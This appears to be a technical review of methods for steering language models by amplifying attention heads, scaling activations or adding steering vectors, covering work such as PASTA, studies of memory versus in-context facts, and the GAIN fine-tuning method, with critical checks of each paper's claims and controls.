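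Multiplying a head's output and adding a fixed vector can have the same effect on one input and different effects on another. Suppose one head outputs (3, 0) and another outputs (0, 4). Doubling the first head's output changes their sum from (3, 4) to (6, 4), and so does adding 3 times the direction (1, 0). On a text where the first head outputs zero, doubling has no effect, but adding the vector still shifts the sum by (3, 0).

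### Steering attention towards chosen words

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang et al., 2023) introduced attention steering with a method called PASTA. The user highlights part of a prompt, such as an instruction. In selected attention heads, PASTA multiplies the weight on everything else by a factor below 1 and then renormalises the weights. A factor of one fifth has the same effect as multiplying the weight on the highlighted part by 5.

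PASTA picks the heads by steering each one separately and measuring the model's performance on small training sets from several tasks. It ranks the heads for each task and keeps only those near the top of every ranking. In the comparison in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), this search takes about two hours, while the paper's own method, SEKA, selects heads in one or two minutes. SEKA selects key-value heads, each of which can serve several attention heads, so the researchers had to convert its selection before trying it with PASTA.

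Other successors remove different parts of the manual work. AutoPASTA, from *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024), first asks the model which part of a text is relevant to a question. It then finds the sentence in the text closest to the reply and steers attention to it while the model answers. SpotLight steers every head, so no heads need to be selected. It adjusts a bias until the instruction receives at least a target share of the attention. For example, raising the share from 0.1 to 0.3 requires adding a bias of about 1.35 to the instruction's scores.

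*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) treats PASTA and SpotLight as changes to the scores before softmax. It reports that attention steering can improve instruction following, but that reallocating attention involves trade-offs. For example, raising the instruction's share of attention from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces the share for the rest of the text from 0.9 to 0.7, a 22% loss. This could make the answer worse if it depends on a fact in the rest of the text, because the steered heads now carry less of that fact.

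Steering the same number of random heads would be a useful control here, because it would show whether the choice of heads matters or whether any extra attention to the instruction would work as well. Uniform scaling would not be useful, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged.

### Memory against context

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used questions about capital cities to study what determines whether a model answers with a remembered fact or a false statement in the text. They measured which answer each attention head favoured, then chose to manipulate L15H7, which favoured the remembered capital, and L19H14, which favoured the one in the text.

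In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), multiplying attention head L15H7's contribution by −0.7 switched 86% of the remembered answers to the answer in the text. The negative multiplier reverses the head's effect, so if the head had been adding 2 to the remembered capital's logit, it would now subtract 1.4. The researchers had less success when they strengthened the heads that favoured memory, as the share of remembered answers never exceeded 20%.

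*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) got better results with a narrower change. Its 10,000 prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small answered with the true word ("Apple") in 4% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B in 30%. The researchers then multiplied the attention weight from the last token to the false word in two GPT-2 heads and three Pythia heads. With a factor of 5, both models gave the true answer about half the time. In GPT-2, this changed 2 of 33,264 attention weights.

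The two GPT-2 heads are L10H7 and L11H10, which also lower the logit of "Mary" in the Mary-and-John sentences. Here they attend to "Google" and lower its logit. The intervention therefore suppresses the competing answer rather than strengthening the memory of "Apple", and "Apple" becomes the top prediction if it was ranked next.

Amplifying a component can change an ability that the component doesn't contain. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Weight Patching* that a component can look decisive because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier ones. They copy a component's weights from an instruction-tuned model into the base model and test whether this restores an internal signal for following instructions. The results suggest that early components supply the signal, while attention heads in the middle layers gather and route it.

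### Does the effect depend on these heads?

Ortu and colleagues' main experiments didn't compare the chosen heads with random ones. Campregher and colleagues repeated the work and added this comparison, applying the same factors to four random selections of heads from the same layers of GPT-2. Up to a factor of 10, the model mostly kept repeating the false statement. Above that, it sometimes gave neither answer. The improvement at moderate factors therefore depends on which heads are amplified, but high factors cause damage even with random heads.

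The reproduction also shows that the useful range is narrow. The table gives GPT-2's number of true answers out of 10,000. In the reworded prompts, one sentence has "Consider" before the subject and "It" before the rest of the statement.

| Prompt | Factor 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences as in the original | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |
| First sentence reworded | 506 | 2,186 | 4,895 | 7,651 | 5,427 | 9 |
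| Second sentence reworded | 87 | 603 | 2,209 | 6,175 | 3,924 | 13 |
| Both sentences reworded | 6 | 45 | 267 | 2,896 | 4,481 | 61 |

At a factor of 100, the true answers almost disappear, likely because the amplified heads overwhelm everything else in the residual stream. For example, if the rest of the stream is (30, 40) and a head writes (2, 0), amplifying the head by a factor of 5 turns the sum by about 6 degrees, and a factor of 100 turns it by about 41. Normalisation then shrinks the other components' contributions.

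The best factor also depends on whether the two sentences have the same structure. It was 10 when they did and 5 when they didn't. Campregher and colleagues suggest that matching structures make the model more likely to copy, so preventing copying takes more suppression.

### Facts or just less copying?

Ortu and colleagues said their intervention strengthened factual recall. Campregher and colleagues tested this by making the first statement true, so that the prompt gave the right answer before asking for it. Amplifying heads that suppress only falsehoods should not affect these answers, but true answers became steadily rarer as the amplification factor rose. In GPT-2, they fell below 90% at a factor of 5. At a factor of 10, they fell below 70% in both GPT-2 and Pythia. Pythia's wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

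This is strong evidence for general copy suppression. In the original prompts, the suppression looked like a preference for facts because the repeated word was always false.

Another test also suggests that much of GPT-2's apparent recall may have been copying from a different part of the prompt. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject already contained the right answer, as "Apple Watch" would in a question whose answer is "Apple". With a factor of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these cases but only 23% of the others. In 45% of the cases without such a hint, it gave neither the true nor the false answer. Pythia, the larger model, depended less on hints, and its true answers rose from about 30% to about 40% even without them. Suppressing the false word therefore does seem to help Pythia recall some facts.

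Campregher and colleagues also sorted the prompts by subject matter. In GPT-2, the size of each important head's contribution varied with the type of answer, but the head always favoured either the true word or the false one. Pythia's heads were more specialised. L24H5 favoured the false word when the answer was a location and the true word when it was a language. Its average contribution across all prompts was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it. L20H18, one of the three heads that Ortu and colleagues amplified in Pythia, mattered a lot for some types of answer and very little for others.

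These domain results come from measuring what each head adds to the logits. The researchers did not amplify the heads separately for each domain, so it is a reasonable but untested guess that a single amplification factor would help with some kinds of question and harm others. They also compared only two models, from different families, so it is hard to attribute the greater specialisation to size.

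### Scaling an activation or adding a direction

Parts of a model other than attention heads can also be amplified. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr and colleagues (2024) learned a separate scaling factor for each of many activation vectors, using a penalty to keep most of the vectors unchanged. Scaling a few vectors was often enough to switch a model between a right and a wrong answer.

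Scaling an activation takes one learned number, whereas additive steering takes 768 in a model with 768-dimensional representations. The result is also easier to interpret, because scaling can only strengthen, weaken or reverse a component's existing output. In another version, the model computes the scaling factor from the activation itself, which makes it a gate by the definition used so far. However, the tasks were small and synthetic, and the largest model had 1.5 billion parameters.

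Additive steering adds an external signal to the model's activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes two influential versions, one from Turner and colleagues and one from Panickssery and colleagues. A common method is to average the activations on texts that show some property, subtract the average on texts that don't, and add the difference to the residual stream.

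Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder in the same way:

$$x' = x + \Delta_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the feature's direction and $\Delta_j$ is the difference between its average activation in the target language and in English. The researchers gave 500 English prompts to Gemma-2-9B and checked the language of each continuation. As a comparison, they asked the instruction-tuned version to generate text in the target language.

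| Target language | Added feature | Written request |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% |

These figures are favourable to steering because the researchers reported the best of three candidate features. They compared the method with prompting but not with random features, and they set the strength to the natural difference $\Delta_j$ instead of testing a range. Adding the features in early layers had little effect. For Spanish and French, layers 29 to 36 best preserved the meaning of the prompt.

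The same model shows why addition can work where amplification might not. Head 12 in layer 29 writes strongly along the Chinese feature when the input is Chinese and along the French feature when it is French. It doesn't stand out this way when the input and feature languages differ, so multiplying its output on an English prompt would probably do little to produce Chinese. Chou and colleagues describe their evidence about heads as correlational, and they did not try scaling this head.

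An added vector can still act through attention. *Steering Where to Listen* (2026) studied models that take both sound and text, and measured the share of attention that went to the sound. Adding a steering vector derived from instructions changed this share significantly, particularly in later layers. Neither a written request to focus on the sound nor a vector derived from the audio changed it much. An added vector can redirect attention because later heads compute their queries and keys from the residual stream, which the vector changes.

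Strength matters for added vectors as well. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) found that some directions have a large effect at a small strength and others need much more. To compare them fairly, they raised each vector's strength until the model's loss had increased by 0.5. This increase raises perplexity by about 65% and is more than ten times the loss difference that the best output gate made in Qiu and colleagues' study. They scored the steered text for both coherence and the intended behaviour, since a vector that produces the right topic in broken sentences has little use.

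### GAIN and the case for multiplication

The interventions so far change a model while it runs. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, propose multiplication as a way to train a model on new kinds of text without damaging what it already does. Their method, GAIN, freezes the model and learns one factor for each component of the heads' joined outputs:

$$\text{output} = [\text{head}_1, \dots, \text{head}_H]\; S\, W_O, \qquad S = \text{diag}(s_1, \dots, s_d)$$

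An extended version, GAIN-FFN, also learns a factor for each neuron in the feed-forward layers. The factors are the same for every input, so they can be multiplied into the existing matrices after training. The main comparison is with LoRA, a popular method that adds a small trained matrix $BA$ to a weight matrix.

Yao and colleagues trained models on eight kinds of text in turn, including medical abstracts, financial news and fiction. Afterwards, they measured perplexity on the first seven. GAIN-FFN improved it by 6.6% to 12.9% in five models with 774 million to 70 billion parameters, while LoRA made it 17.9% to 36.1% worse. LoRA did better on the text each model was currently learning. In GPT-2 Large, it lowered perplexity by 21.4%, compared with 17.9% for GAIN-FFN and 10.8% for GAIN.

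The proposed explanation is that multiplication can't add new output directions. An attention layer's output is a weighted sum of the rows of $W_O$. Multiplying the rows by nonzero factors changes their proportions in the sum but not their span, which is the set of vectors they can produce. Adding $BA$ can produce vectors outside that span.

The algebra is correct, but it may not rule anything out. $W_O$ is a square matrix, with 1,280 rows of 1,280 components in GPT-2 Large. If no row is a weighted sum of the others, the rows span all 1,280 dimensions, and LoRA can't leave that span either. Yao and colleagues don't report whether any row is.

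Amplification can also distort the output greatly while keeping it within the span of the rows of $W_O$. Suppose the rows are (2, 2) and (1, −1). For inputs of length 1, the largest output lies along (1, 1) and has length 2.83. Tripling the second row gives (2, 2) and (3, −3), and the largest output then lies along (1, −1) and has length 4.24. The rows span the whole plane in both cases, but the dominant direction has turned by 90 degrees.

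This contradicts a corollary in the paper that diagonal scaling leaves the leading output directions unchanged, and the paper's own measurements contradict it too. If the corollary were correct, the overlap between the ten leading directions before and after training would be exactly 1 for GAIN, but it averaged 0.88, compared with 0.91 for GAIN-FFN and 0.53 for LoRA. The multiplicative methods therefore preserved these directions better than LoRA did, but not fully. Part of the difference may be because they changed the weights less overall, by 10 to 14% compared with 24% for LoRA.

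### What happens when the gains grow?

Raising the learning rate pushes GAIN-FFN's factors further from 1. The results for GPT-2 Large after all eight kinds of text were:

| Learning rate | Range of factors | Perplexity on the text being learned | Perplexity on earlier texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.24 to 1.77 | 17.9% better | 12.9% better |
| 0.003 | −0.51 to 2.28 | 21.9% better | 6.7% better |
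| 0.01 | −1.33 to 3.11 | 22.5% better | 13.5% worse |

At the highest rate, some factors became strongly negative and reversed the signals they multiplied. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, the span argument still holds for negative factors, but the model got worse at the earlier texts even though the span was preserved. They call this instability rather than forgetting.

The middle row is better evidence for multiplication than the theorem is. At that rate, GAIN-FFN learned the new texts about as well as LoRA and still improved on the earlier ones. However, additive updates can also do both. When the researchers added a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier texts, LoRA improved by 21.5% on the text being learned and by 5.3% on the earlier ones. Mixing in a few old examples raised the improvement on earlier texts to 13.7%. Both remedies require knowing when one kind of text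 ends and the next begins, but GAIN does not. In a longer test with 19 kinds of text, even plain LoRA improved on the earlier ones by 2% on average.

Yao and colleagues checked how much the factors learned from five kinds of text had in common, and found that 20 to 40% of the variation was shared. Keeping only the shared part retained 81% of the improvement on other texts. So some of GAIN's benefit seems to come from a general correction to the model's feature weights, which may be why the model improves on texts it has already finished learning. Yao and colleagues did not compare the learned factors with random ones or with a single uniform factor.

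GAIN-FFN's side effects outside the training texts were mostly small. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, it lowered accuracy in all five models by 0.8 to 2.5 points, while LoRA lowered it by 2.3 to 14.9 points. GAIN-FFN also helped in one hard case, when GPT-2 Large, an English model, was trained on German Wikipedia. The model improved by 7.4% with GAIN-FFN and 10.5% with LoRA, although a method that only reweights existing features should struggle with unfamiliar material.

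### Does a head keep the same role?

Amplifying a head by a fixed factor assumes that the head does much the same thing each time. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested this assumption by giving five models the same facts but different tasks. Each prompt listed the arrows between three points, A, B and C. One task was to decide whether a path led from A through B to C, and the other was to decide whether an arrow led directly from A to C.

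The researchers shifted a head's output slightly in both directions and measured the response in later parts of the model. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, one head's influence on a second was −0.0145 in the path task and 0.001 in the direct-arrow task, in standardised units. The first head's influence on a third more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. Both tasks used the same facts, heads and weights.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, adding a vector in an early layer also switched the task, making the model read a different fact from the one the written instruction specified. The same later heads then responded to the new fact, and their influence on one another moved towards the pattern for the new task. Random vectors served as a control.

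The size of this change varied between models. Mohapatra and Bassett predicted one head's output from another's, using either a rule fitted to the current task state or an average of the rules for both states. Compared with the averaged rule, the state-specific rule reduced the error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen.

The experiment shifted the heads' outputs instead of multiplying them and used artificial tasks, so it doesn't show how a fixed gain would perform on ordinary text. It is still a reason to test a gain on tasks beyond the one used to choose it. PASTA's requirement that a head help on several tasks is a partial safeguard, but the head could still have a different effect on a task outside the search.
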